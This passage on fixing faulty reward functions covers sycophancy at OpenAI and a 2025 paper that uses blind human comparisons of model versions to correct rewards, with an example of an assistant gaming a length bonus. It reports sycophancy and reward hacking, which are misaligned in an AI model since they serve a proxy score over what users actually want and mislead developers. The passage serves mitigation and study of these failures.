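A limit can't protect a quality that nobody measures, as OpenAI discovered with sycophancy. The developer should also have people compare conversations from the highest-scoring version with conversations from an older, trusted version, without seeing the scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of this kind to correct a faulty reward. When people prefer the older version's behaviour but the reward is higher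 for the new version's, the method mainly lowers the reward for what the new version did. In simulations, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For the assistant with the length bonus, the comparisons would show that readers prefer the shorter responses, and the developer could reduce the bonus before training again.
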